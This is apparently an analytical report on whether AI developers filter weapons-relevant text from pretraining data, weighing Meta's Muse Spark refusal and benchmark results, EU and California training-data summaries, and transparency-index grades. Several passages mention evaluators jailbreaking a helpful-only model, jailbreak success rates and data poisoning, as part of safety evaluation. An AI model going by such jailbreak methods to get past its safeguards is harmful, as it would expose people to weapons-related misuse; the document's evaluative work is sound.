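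In the chemical and biological section of the safety report, Meta uses refusal rates as evidence that its protections work. Its main test was BioTIER, a set of 501 biosecurity prompts from the group SecureBio. Meta found that Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for GPT-5.4. Meta AI also refused 99.4% of Meta's own questions about chemical weapons.

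These are good results for the whole product. Meta AI includes the trained model, a system prompt and separate safeguards against misuse, and any of these could have caused a refusal. Meta would have got the same 98.0% if the safeguards had caused every refusal and the data filter had had no effect.

Meta reports what Muse Spark knows as evidence of risk. It tested the model on two sets of laboratory questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting of virology experiments, and the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority. SecureBio labelled 63 of the 101 text-only VCT questions and 87 of the 100 HPCT questions as ones a model should refuse, and Meta used these labels to measure refusals separately.

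| Model | VCT accuracy | Labelled VCT questions refused | HPCT accuracy | Labelled HPCT questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (refusals: Meta AI) | 49.7% | 86.7% | 55.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 8.6% | 63.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 2.2% | 64.3% | 4.0% |

Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on virology, but Meta AI refused ten times as large a share of the labelled questions. The comparison is imperfect because Meta measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions but refusals on questions that called for a written answer. It also tested the rival models through their APIs, without any extra guardrails the consumer apps might have. Even so, the refusal rates are clearly no guide to the accuracy scores.

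The HPCT scores are the only sign of a knowledge gap. Muse Spark matched or beat both rivals on VCT and a related molecular biology test, but trailed them by seven to nine points on HPCT, which covers dangerous human pathogens, the subject a biological weapons filter would be most likely to affect. This evidence is weak because, with 100 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about five points. A helpful-only version of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.1, later scored 61.9%, so the earlier gap may have come partly from Muse Spark's reluctance to discuss pathogens, even in answers that didn't count as refusals.

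The same report allows a rough upper limit on the filter's effect. The helpful-only Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues used, which is 63.4 points above guessing. A perfect score would be 75 points above guessing. So even if an unfiltered Muse Spark would have got every question right, filtering can have cut the score above guessing by no more than about 15%:

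(75 − 63.4) ÷ 75 = 0.155

The limit is about 19% for the chemistry part, where the model scored 85.6%. The real effects were probably much smaller, because the highest biology score among the models Meta tested was 90.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an unfiltered Muse Spark would have scored the same, the reduction would be under 3%. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, and O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter produced a 42% reduction, though both teams used far weaker models.

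This calculation assumes that the helpful-only version had the same filtered pretraining as the released model. That is very likely, since Meta describes it as a version that skipped alignment training. The limit also applies only to what WMDP covers, and a filter that removed only attack manuals could leave the score unchanged. But either Meta didn't remove the broader biology around weapons the way O'Brien and colleagues did, or it tried to and the model still learned nearly all of it from the remaining text.

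### Tests closer to weapons work

Meta also ran tests that a narrow filter should affect. It worked with Faculty, a consultancy, to write 44 tasks on the steps most likely to stop a real attacker. The tasks cover making and purifying chemical agents, acquiring and producing biological ones, and practical parts of an attack, such as planning and security. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points, and "likely enabling" if it earned 70%.

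Meta tested the helpful-only Muse Spark without internet access or other tools. Its answers could draw only on the prompt and its training, which is the right set-up for judging a data filter. Meta found that the model reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 operational tasks.

The operational score has little bearing on the filter, since planning and security are general skills that a model could learn from ordinary text. The chemical and biological scores are more informative, and they suggest that much of the relevant knowledge survived. For comparison, Meta tested a leading open-weight model, which it doesn't name. That model reached the mark on 8 chemical and 9 biological tasks, and it did badly in the same areas as Muse Spark. Both managed 2 of the 5 purification tasks, and on producing biological agents Muse Spark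 managed 4 of 11 and the other model 5. The difficulty of these tasks is a simpler explanation for the low scores than Meta's filter. If the filter had caused Muse Spark's low scores, the other model would share them only by coincidence or because its developer had filtered the same material.

The absolute numbers are easy to overinterpret. The experts disagreed about which mistakes should count as critical failures, so Meta reported only the points, and an answer could earn half the marks and still contain an error that would ruin the attempt. There were also so few tasks that a difference of one or two between models means very little.

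Meta concluded from all these tests that an "unmitigated" Muse Spark would be high risk for chemical and biological weapons. But if Meta applied the filter at the pretraining stage, the model it rated already had one mitigation. The filter may have made that model somewhat less dangerous, but not enough to change the "high risk" rating, and Meta relied on other safeguards to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

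Meta writes that even the helpful-only version refused some of these tasks, because it contains "residual safety data that cannot be fully removed", and the testers had to use a jailbreak to get answers. Meta doesn't explain where this data entered training. It may have mixed examples of safe behaviour into an early stage that the helpful-only version shares. If so, Meta's early training data could well contribute to refusals, but through examples the company added rather than data it removed.

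### A safety case that rests on refusals

Meta's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (updated in April 2026), helps explain why the company measured refusals so thoroughly. For chemical and biological risks, the framework describes mitigations that "may include refusals on high-risk topics", through safety training and through systems that stop dangerous outputs after release. The examples in that passage don't include pretraining data filtering.

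The passage also gives an illustrative pass mark, under which a model should refuse or respond safely on BioTIER at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of jailbreaks. Meta AI did far better than that. But a model could meet the second mark even if more than half of the attacks succeeded, and the harm would then depend on what the model knew. A data filter would be valuable in that situation, though Meta could satisfy this part of its policy without one.

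The policy also defines a higher risk level, "critical", partly by what a model could contribute before its full release, including through theft of the weights. The refusals that Meta measured for Muse Spark would be little help against a thief. Data filtering would probably hold up better, as the fine-tuning tests by O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning of Muse Spark, reasoning that users don't have the weights. That is reasonable for judging the risk from ordinary users, but it leaves out weight theft, the threat against which data filtering has its clearest advantage.

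Meta's policy sets no threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta treats them as an emerging area, arguing, as Anthropic does, that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the materials. This may be why the launch post mentions only biological and chemical weapons. The post does not indicate whether Meta filters text about nuclear weapons.

Meta also says in both the policy and the safety report that it is interested in giving trusted researchers access to its models' chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted laboratories, this is a reason to expect a narrow filter.

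Meta says it withholds the full list of its safeguards because publishing it would weaken them, which could explain some of what is missing. But leaving the filter out of the chemical and biological section didn't keep it secret, because Meta had already announced it in its launch post. The omission also fits poorly with the updated policy, in which Meta promises that these reports will describe the mitigations it implemented and give enough evidence to justify its rating of the remaining risk. If Meta thought the filter mattered to that rating, one would expect the company to describe it there.

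Meta could measure the filter's effect without publishing anything an attacker could use, and it already has most of what it needs to do so. To check its new pretraining recipe, it trained a series of small models and compared how much computation each recipe needed to reach a given level of performance. It could train the same series with and without the weapons filter and report the difference in their scores on chemistry and biology questions. Rathi and Radford measured their filters this way. The results might not hold exactly for a model of Muse Spark's size, but they would be the first direct evidence of what the filter does.

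### Muse Spark 1.1 and later models

Three months later, Meta released an updated model and again reported on both its refusals and its knowledge. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, shows that the two can change independently.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded, general harmful requests | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| BioTIER prompts refused by the full system | 98.0% | 97.7% |
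| WMDP biology, helpful-only version | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| WMDP chemistry, helpful-only version | 85.6% | 87.0% |

The new model was much better at resisting jailbreaks than the previous one, and its knowledge of biology and chemistry had not decreased. The jailbreak test covers harmful requests in general, so the improvement on weapons questions alone may have been different. Still, the result is clear evidence that safety training can improve jailbreak resistance without reducing a model's knowledge.

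Meta again rated the model "high risk" before mitigations. In the chemical and biological section, Meta lists refusals, resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), deterrence of persistent misuse and user monitoring. It also says it developed new safeguards for the API that now let outside developers use the model. Meta doesn't mention filtering pretraining data in that section.

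The new interface probably makes a data filter less useful, because developers can write their own instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 and connect it to tools, including, in principle, a library of scientific papers that covers whatever Meta removed. Some of the model's new abilities also depend less on remembered text. Its average score on a set of computational biology tasks, such as predicting which mutations would harm a bacterium, rose from 39.2 to 55.2. The model does these tasks by writing code and running specialist software. Those skills come from ordinary programming and biology, so removing weapons manuals from the pretraining data would do little to prevent them.

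Meta has built other products on the same base. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model reason together before answering. Meta says this change is made when the model is running, and places this version at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. The original pretraining filter, whatever it removed, presumably still applies.

Meta made its April statement about pretraining data filtering for Muse Spark, so it is less clear that the statement applies to the Muse Wonder series, which Meta announced in October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents these models as the company's most capable and the next step in scaling up from its earlier ones. A larger model may train on a larger or newer corpus.

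## What do the legally required training-data summaries add?

In the documents discussed so far, developers largely chose what to disclose about their training data. The EU and California now require them to publish summaries of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published the EU version for at least one model. None of the EU forms examined here mentions weapons, but some contain details about filtering that the system cards leave out.

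Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a Public Summary of Training Content by the day of release. The template, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has three sections, covering general information about the model and its data, data sources, and data processing. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office began enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

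Companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five completed forms by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The total later reached 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin.

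### Illegal content and hazardous content

In section 3.2 of the form, developers describe how they kept illegal content out of the training data. The European Commission singles out child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of copyrighted work. Illegal content overlaps only a little with hazardous data.

| Example | Illegal content under section 3.2? | Could it help someone make a weapon? |
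|---|---|---|
| An image of child sexual abuse | Yes | No |
| A pirated novel | Yes | No |
| A terrorist group's manual on dispersing a toxin | Probably | Yes |
| A licensed virology paper on how a virus spreads between mammals | No | Possibly |
| A pirated copy of the same paper | Yes | Possibly |

A developer that replaces a pirated virology paper with a licensed copy removes the illegal content, but its model still learns the same virology.

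The terrorist manual belongs to both categories. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 filter targeted text with "limited or no legitimate use" and would probably have caught many documents like it. A developer could therefore reasonably report a narrow weapons filter in section 3.2, but not a broad filter that removed lawful virology or toxicology.

The form also doesn't require most other details that would help someone judge a weapons filter. The Commission deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", so developers don't have to give criteria or thresholds. They also don't have to separate pretraining data from post-training data, since the form covers both. They report the size of the data only after processing, and in very wide ranges. A developer that filtered 8% out of a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would have 18.4 trillion left and would tick "more than 10 trillion",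 the same box it would have ticked without a filter.

### The forms for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, that it removes illegal content through measures such as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". "Scoring" suggests a classifier like the one Chen and colleagues built. "Blocking" could mean refusing to collect pages from certain websites or discarding documents after collecting them.

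This is slightly more informative than the Opus 5 system card, whose sentence about "deduplication and classification" doesn't specify what the filtering targets. The form shows that Anthropic uses some of its filtering to remove illegal content, which most people would have assumed.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is more specific, listing "automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". But OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" these, which doesn't confirm that it used any particular one on Astra's data. The Commission's instructions for this section also give keywords and model-based classifiers as examples, so OpenAI could have adapted much of its list from them, though it may well use both.

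Hash-matching isn't among the Commission's examples. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. A developer can compare the fingerprint of every file in its corpus with those of known abuse images and delete any matches, without anyone having to look at the images. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so tools for finding images often use "perceptual" hashes, which can still match a picture after someone has resized or compressed it.

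Hash-matching works well for abuse images because people share copies of the same files, but a method can be described in many ways, each with a different fingerprint. Hash-matching could therefore remove exact copies of a known weapons manual, but it would miss a translation or a forum post explaining the same procedure. Keyword rules and classifiers could catch some of those, but OpenAI mentions these tools only as ways to find unlawful material.

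Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI says it filtered Astra's text, audio and video for "quality and safety", and it says the same about the web pages it crawled. The Astra system card mentions only a "data processing pipeline" and a reduction in personal information. The form is therefore evidence that OpenAI shortened its system card rather than stopped filtering for safety. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI still filters for CBRN, because "safety" could refer only to other hazards, such as abuse images.

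The form also suggests that Astra's corpus contains a lot of lawful technical material. OpenAI lists academic, research and patent repositories among the most relevant kinds of website it crawled. A filter for illegal content would leave nearly all of this, including any weapons-relevant material.

OpenAI is much more exact about piracy. It uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. Anyone can look up which sites are on that list, although OpenAI doesn't promise to exclude them all. It gives no comparable reference for dangerous material.

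Both companies marked the optional box for "other information" about data processing as not applicable. The Commission suggests using the box for information relevant to people's rights under EU law. A weapons filter has little to do with those rights, so a company might reasonably leave it out. But the Commission also lets developers disclose more than the minimum. In one sentence each, OpenAI could have said whether it ran the GPT-4.5 weapons filter on Astra's corpus, and Anthropic could have said whether the material it removed from Claude Opus 4.6's training data was also excluded from Opus 5's.

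Opus 4.6 may not have a form of its own. The AI Accountability Lab lists it among 46 models that appear to need a form but for which the Lab couldn't find one. Such a form would have been an obvious place to describe the data removal.

### Google, Meta, xAI and others

The other three forms are Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpacexAI is xAI's current legal name. Its form also covers Grok 4.6.

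| Developer and model | Date of form | Measures described under illegal content | Optional box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July 2026 | Safety filtering, which "may involve" removing pornographic or violent content and content that violates CSAM laws | Blank |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 July 2026 | "Cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" | N/A |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Filtering, keyword-based rules, model-based classifiers | Blank |

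Google's form adds nothing about filtering to the Gemini 3 Pro model card, since Google reuses the same passage. But the answer shows that developers can use section 3.2, which is about illegal content, to report on lawful material they consider harmful. Google used it to report on pornographic and violent content, much of which is legal, and could have mentioned weapons-relevant text in the same sentence.

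The form may not cover Google's newer training data. Google lists models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash as members of the family, and last updated the form before releasing Gemini 3.6 Flash. The AI Accountability Lab couldn't find a form for either 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash.

Meta disclosed less in its EU form than it had already said elsewhere. In April it cited pretraining data filtering as one reason Muse Spark refuses to help with biological and chemical weapons. Its July form for the same model contains only general terms, and two of them, "summarization" and "ratings", don't necessarily involve removing anything. Since Meta left weapons out of its form after publicly linking its filtering to them, the same omission by OpenAI or Anthropic is very weak evidence that they have no such filter.

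xAI writes that its measures "include" the three in the table, which is firmer than OpenAI's "may include". They seem to be a recent addition. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised xAI's form for describing no relevant measures against illegal content. The second version, which has them, came out five days later. The criticism may have prompted the change, although xAI also had to update the form for Grok 4.6. Even in the new version, xAI doesn't name child abuse material, let alone weapons.

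Parts of the xAI and OpenAI forms are identical. Both companies write that public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training", then add the same sentence about reducing personal information. One company probably borrowed the wording from the other, or both borrowed it from a third document. The statements may still be true, and the AI Office can penalise an inaccurate form, but the shared wording is a reason not to read much into OpenAI's use of the word "safety".

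The AI Accountability Lab has also found forms for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, several of Microsoft's MAI models, Cohere's Command A+ and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro. It gave none of them more than a C+ for either transparency or usefulness. In its August review, the lab objected to Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, because readers can't tell whether the company used them. OpenAI's wording has the same problem.

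The lab's grades are a poor guide to what a form reveals about weapons-relevant data, because Blankvoort and colleagues designed the scoring mainly around whether people can use a form to enforce their copyright, privacy and other rights. Only 17 of their 242 metrics concern data processing. A developer could list every website it crawled and earn a high grade without disclosing anything about hazardous data.

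### California's AB 2013

California's disclosure law is better suited to weapons filtering. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative AI systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 items the summary must cover. Under the ninth, developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and for what purpose. This covers lawful as well as illegal content, so if a developer removed lawful virology papers to make a model less dangerous, a full answer would mention it.

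In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI says in one sentence that it processes its datasets "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models", and in another it mentions reducing personal information. It doesn't list safety as a purpose, although it says in its EU form that it filtered Astra's data for safety, and it described removing CBRN material in several system cards. The California statement is therefore incomplete by OpenAI's own account. It refers readers to the system cards for more information, and the older cards are far more useful on weapons filtering than either legal summary.

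Anthropic's California statement is longer. According to Goodwin, Anthropic describes tools that obscure sensitive data and post-training methods that limit the personal information in a model's answers. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that Anthropic also lists "safety and adversarial data" among its types of training data. Anthropic adds this data, presumably to teach its models to behave safely, so it isn't evidence of a filter. Johnston criticises the statement for leaving out how Anthropic filters its data, and neither he nor Goodwin reports any mention of weapons.

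Johnston also fairly faults the law itself for not specifically requiring developers to address information on biological weapons or the steps they took to filter it. The ninth item is broad enough to cover a weapons filter, but the statute doesn't define "high-level summary", so a developer can give a general answer like OpenAI's and argue that it has complied.

xAI has published a California statement too, which Johnston considers similarly vague. It has also sued to block the law. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. The trade-secret argument is much more plausible for a list of datasets, which a competitor could copy, than for a sentence stating that a developer removed weapons-relevant text.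 OpenAI published sentences of that kind in several system cards before any law asked for them.

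## What can outside reviews and published test results show about the filtering?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI companies on transparency since 2023, and they award some points for describing how a company processes its training data. The grades measure disclosure, so a company with an excellent filter could still score zero. Test scores may be a more direct check, since a model that never trained on weapons-relevant text should do worse on questions about it, but it's hard to tell how much worse without a matched unfiltered model, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 illustrate.

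### The 2023 and 2024 grades

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies' public documents on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. A developer that removed harmful content could earn the "harmful data filtration" point by describing its filter, but vague statements earned nothing. Because the index was meant to reward openness, developers also generally earned points for disclosing that they didn't do something.

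Four models earned the filtration point. Llama 2, BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 had published weights, and GPT-4 was closed. Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan Text and the models from Cohere, AI21 Labs and Inflection scored zero.

GPT-4 earned its point for a description of filtering erotic content, not weapons-relevant data. *OpenAI* (2024), a report by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the relevant passage. OpenAI had used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content", then removed them from the pretraining data. The description is clear about the target, training stage and method, but someone who saw only the score might assume that the filter covered more dangerous material. A developer would also have earned the point by stating that it removed no harmful content.

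*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because developers disclosed things they hadn't made public before. OpenAI's total rose by one point. The company again earned the filtration point for its erotic-text filter and disclosed nothing new about that filter.

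### The December 2025 grades

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced many of the earlier indicators and no longer has a separate point for harmful-data filters. Three broader indicators now cover which data-processing methods a developer uses, what each is for, and how the developer carries it out. To earn the first point, a developer has to disclose all its methods. The graders' sample answers include removing child abuse images and toxic data, but not removing weapons-relevant text.

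| Model | Methods | Purpose | Techniques | Graders' main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | List of methods may be incomplete; purposes and techniques withheld |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "No substantive information" about all the processing |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Purposes given; list of methods may be incomplete |

The Claude 4 grades come from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The graders quoted Anthropic's sentence about "deduplication and classification" and objected that "including" left the list open and that "cleaning" and "filtering" could each cover many processes. The Opus 5 sentence has the same faults. Anthropic withheld the purposes and techniques as proprietary. That is a fair reason not to publish a working filter's design, but a competitor would gain very little from learning that one of Anthropic's classifiers screens for nerve agents.

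In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's three answers are sentences from the data section of the o3 system card. When asked about the purpose of each method, OpenAI mentioned only reducing personal information. That answer would have been a natural place to repeat the criterion it had published for GPT-4.5's weapons filter in February 2025. The omission is weak evidence about o3's data, because OpenAI left most of the other questions about training data blank.

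Google wrote in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that it applies safety filtering to its pretraining data "for our strictest policies". It was quoting its Gemini 2.5 technical report, and the Gemini 2.5 model cards leave this detail out. The statement makes clear that the filtering happens in pretraining and links it to Google's content policies, including the one on dangerous content. But Google doesn't say which policies are the strictest, so it might have filtered for all six kinds of content it lists or only for child sexual abuse material.

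Google also says that detailed reporting on its datasets could help attackers poison them (plant documents that make a model misbehave). That is a good reason to withhold a list of sources, and perhaps a filter's exact rules, but not to withhold whether the filter covers CBRN, because that information would be of almost no use to someone planting documents.

The difference between Google's one point and OpenAI's zero shouldn't count for much. Google earned its point partly for saying that it filters data to "mitigate risks" and make the data more reliable. OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons, but in its answer about methods. It also named two tools, the Moderation API and safety classifiers, while Google named none. Some of the difference in scores seems to come from how the companies filled in the form.

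The new indicators also give developers little reason to measure a filter's effect. Developers can earn a point for evaluating mitigations and disclosing the results, but Wan and colleagues define that indicator as covering only post-training mitigations. Under a literal reading, a developer could publish a careful paired comparison of its pretraining filter and still not earn the point.

The average total fell to about 40 in 2025, with xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. OpenAI dropped 14 points from the year before, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. These falls are hard to interpret because the indicators changed, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had previously disclosed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

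The index's three editions are of limited value for weapons filtering because their timing meant they missed most of the statements worth grading. The graders assessed OpenAI on GPT-4 twice and then, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), on o3. OpenAI's clearest statements about CBRN filtering concerned GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, none of which the graders assessed. Anthropic's note about Opus 4.6 and Meta's claim about Muse Spark both came after the 2025 edition.

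### Opus 5's virology score

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that includes images. Meta used the text-only questions for Muse Spark. Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.56 for Mythos 5, while human experts averaged 0.221. If Anthropic had removed virology from the training data, one might expect a much lower score.

Anthropic ran the test on several snapshots of Opus 5, which are versions saved at different points in training, and on a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score to estimate the most the model could do. This makes it less likely that refusals lowered the result, but it doesn't help show what a data filter did, because a filter would presumably affect all the versions.

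Choosing the highest score also makes small differences between models less reliable. Suppose four snapshots each had a true score of 0.56, with independent chance errors of about 0.03. The highest of the four would average about 0.59, so a gap as large as the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could arise by chance. Mythos 5's score may be inflated by a similar amount if Anthropic chose it the same way.

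At least three explanations fit the 0.59. The scores for an unfiltered twin in this table are invented.

| What Anthropic might have done | Opus 5 | Unfiltered twin | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed no weapons-relevant text | 0.59 | 0.59 | None |
| Removed weapons manuals but kept ordinary virology | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Removed a lot of virology from a very capable model's data | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

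With no filter, the score simply reflects what the model learned from all the available text and how well it reasons.

The test covers troubleshooting laboratory work, which a model can learn from ordinary papers and protocols. A narrow filter like the one OpenAI described for GPT-4.5 would leave nearly all of those in the training data, so it could remove everything it targets without visibly changing the score.

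The third explanation is that a broader filter removed useful knowledge but the model's general ability made up for the loss. A strong model can work out some answers from basic biology, read the images better, or piece together facts that the filter missed. Greater size had a similar effect on Roland and colleagues' filtered models. Even a score far above the experts' average therefore doesn't rule out that the filter had a substantial effect.

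The same problem affects comparisons between model generations. Opus 5 scored 0.12 higher than Opus 4.8. Anthropic might have loosened a filter between the two models, kept it the same while the model's reasoning improved, or even tightened it if the reasoning improved enough.

A score can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses.

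### Limits on what a filter could have done

The scores limit how large a filter's effect could have been. An unfiltered Opus 5 could have scored at most 0.41 higher on the virology test, where a perfect score is 1, but this limit is too loose to be of much use. The similar calculation for Muse Spark gave a tighter limit because that model got nearly 90% of WMDP's biology questions right. An easy test can therefore be better than a hard one for ruling out a large effect, because a model that gets most answers right can't have lost many to filtering.

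Anthropic also ran two long tasks on designing and acquiring a virus, which are closer to weapons work. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 out of 1, so a filter can have lowered its scores by at most about 0.20 and 0.13. These limits apply only to the tasks as Anthropic set them. A model that can look things up as it works may do well despite gaps in what it learned in pretraining.

Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, provided two further tests. In one, the model got a set of RNA sequences with scores and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones, without being told what the scores measured. Opus 5's average score was higher than those of three quarters of the human participants. A filter on biology text would hardly affect this result, because the task mostly requires data analysis.

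The other Dyno test is more informative. The model predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would still assemble properly. Even without a specialised protein model to help, Opus 5 did better than a standard protein model used on its own. It had evidently learned a good deal about how viral shells fit together, which is evidence against a filter that removed virology wholesale. A filter aimed at dangerous pathogens could have kept that material, since gene therapy researchers use this virus widely.

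Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 also provides a little evidence. Anthropic gave the two models nearly equal scores for general capability, and they scored about the same on the virology test. If Anthropic had filtered virology heavily out of only one model's data, their virology scores would probably differ more. It more likely treated both models' data in much the same way, or any difference was too narrow to affect this test. The comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic filtered both or neither.

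Another approach is to look for uneven scores, since a good weapons filter should lower a model's performance on dangerous subjects more than on closely related harmless ones. Opus 5's results might seem to fit this pattern. Its virology score rose by a quarter, but Anthropic describes its performance as similar to Opus 4.8's in a test of designing DNA fragments that would evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies. In that test, Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method.

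The gap between the scores for evading a screening system and answering virology questions is not good evidence of a filter. The two tasks require different skills, so the scores could easily differ in an unfiltered model. The screening test also covered only ten pathogens, and Anthropic warns that parts of the grading vary between models because of how the test works.

There is even less evidence about the filtering of chemical weapons data. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5, and all five automated tests in its chemical and biological section are about biology. If Anthropic removed text on nerve agents from the training data, those results would probably not show it.

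### Missing comparisons

A paired comparison would separate these explanations, because the filtered and unfiltered models would have the same general ability and take the same test. Anthropic doesn't report one in the chemical and biological section of the Opus 5 card. OpenAI didn't publish one for the filter it described in the GPT-4.5 card, and neither Google's Gemini 3 Pro card nor Meta's safety report on Muse Spark contains one. Anthropic has published paired comparisons in its research, including the one by Chen and colleagues, but those models were trained as experiments.

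Pretraining a large model twice, with and without filtering, is too expensive for developers to do for their main releases. But cost doesn't explain the lack of such comparisons between small models, which would be far more informative than another virology score from the filtered model alone.

To detect a narrow filter, the developer would also need questions about the removed material itself. It could keep those questions private and publish only the scores.

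### What silence shows

Not mentioning weapons is evidence against a filter only if a developer with a filter would probably have mentioned them. OpenAI's documents give a rough idea of how often such a developer does. OpenAI reported CBRN filtering somewhere in its cards for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, but only the GPT-4o card mentions CBRN in its data section.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer filters weapons-relevant text. If developers with such a filter mention it in the data section 20% of the time, and developers without one never claim to have it, then silence in that section should lower the reader's estimate only slightly:

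0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44, or 44%

If developers with a filter mentioned it 90% of the time, finding no mention would lower the estimate to 9%. The 20% rate comes from five cards by one company, so it may not apply to others. But it is a good reason not to treat a data section that doesn't mention filtering as proof that the developer didn't filter.

An omission from a risk report should be stronger evidence, but 90% is probably still too high, because Anthropic could easily have left out its short note about Opus 4.6.

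A developer can truthfully say "we filter harmful content" and still leave every document about nerve agents in its corpus. OpenAI filtered harmful content for GPT-4 and described the filter well enough to earn a point from Stanford's graders, but the description covered only erotic text. If developers with and without a weapons filter would be equally likely to make a statement, reading it should not change the 50% estimate.

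### Should readers be charitable?

Readers can reasonably assume that a general statement about filtering covers at least the worst weapons material. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and a narrow filter removes almost no useful knowledge. The companies already run classifiers over their data, employ specialists in biological and chemical risks, and would be seriously embarrassed if a model recited a weapons manual.

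Companies have also kept filters without mentioning them where readers would expect. OpenAI said it reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, but its standard paragraph for GPT-5 that month didn't mention weapons. Meta publicly linked its data filtering to weapons, but later left weapons out of its EU form for Muse Spark.

A developer may also write only briefly about filtering because it doesn't expect much from it. If filtering is only an additional layer of defence, as OpenAI described it in the GPT-4o card, it's reasonable to cover it in one sentence and give more space to the other safeguards.

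This case is fairly persuasive for OpenAI, which has described a CBRN filter several times and would have had little reason to drop such a narrow filter. It is weaker for a company that has never mentioned weapons when describing its training data. A charitable reading of that company's filtering statement rests almost entirely on general assumptions about how sensible developers behave.

Assuming that a company probably did something sensible also doesn't provide the details that matter for safety. Even if every general statement about filtering does cover weapons, the filter behind it might have removed a few hundred manuals or a large part of the virology material, or it might have missed most of its targets. Someone estimating how much harm a jailbroken model could do would need to know which of these happened.

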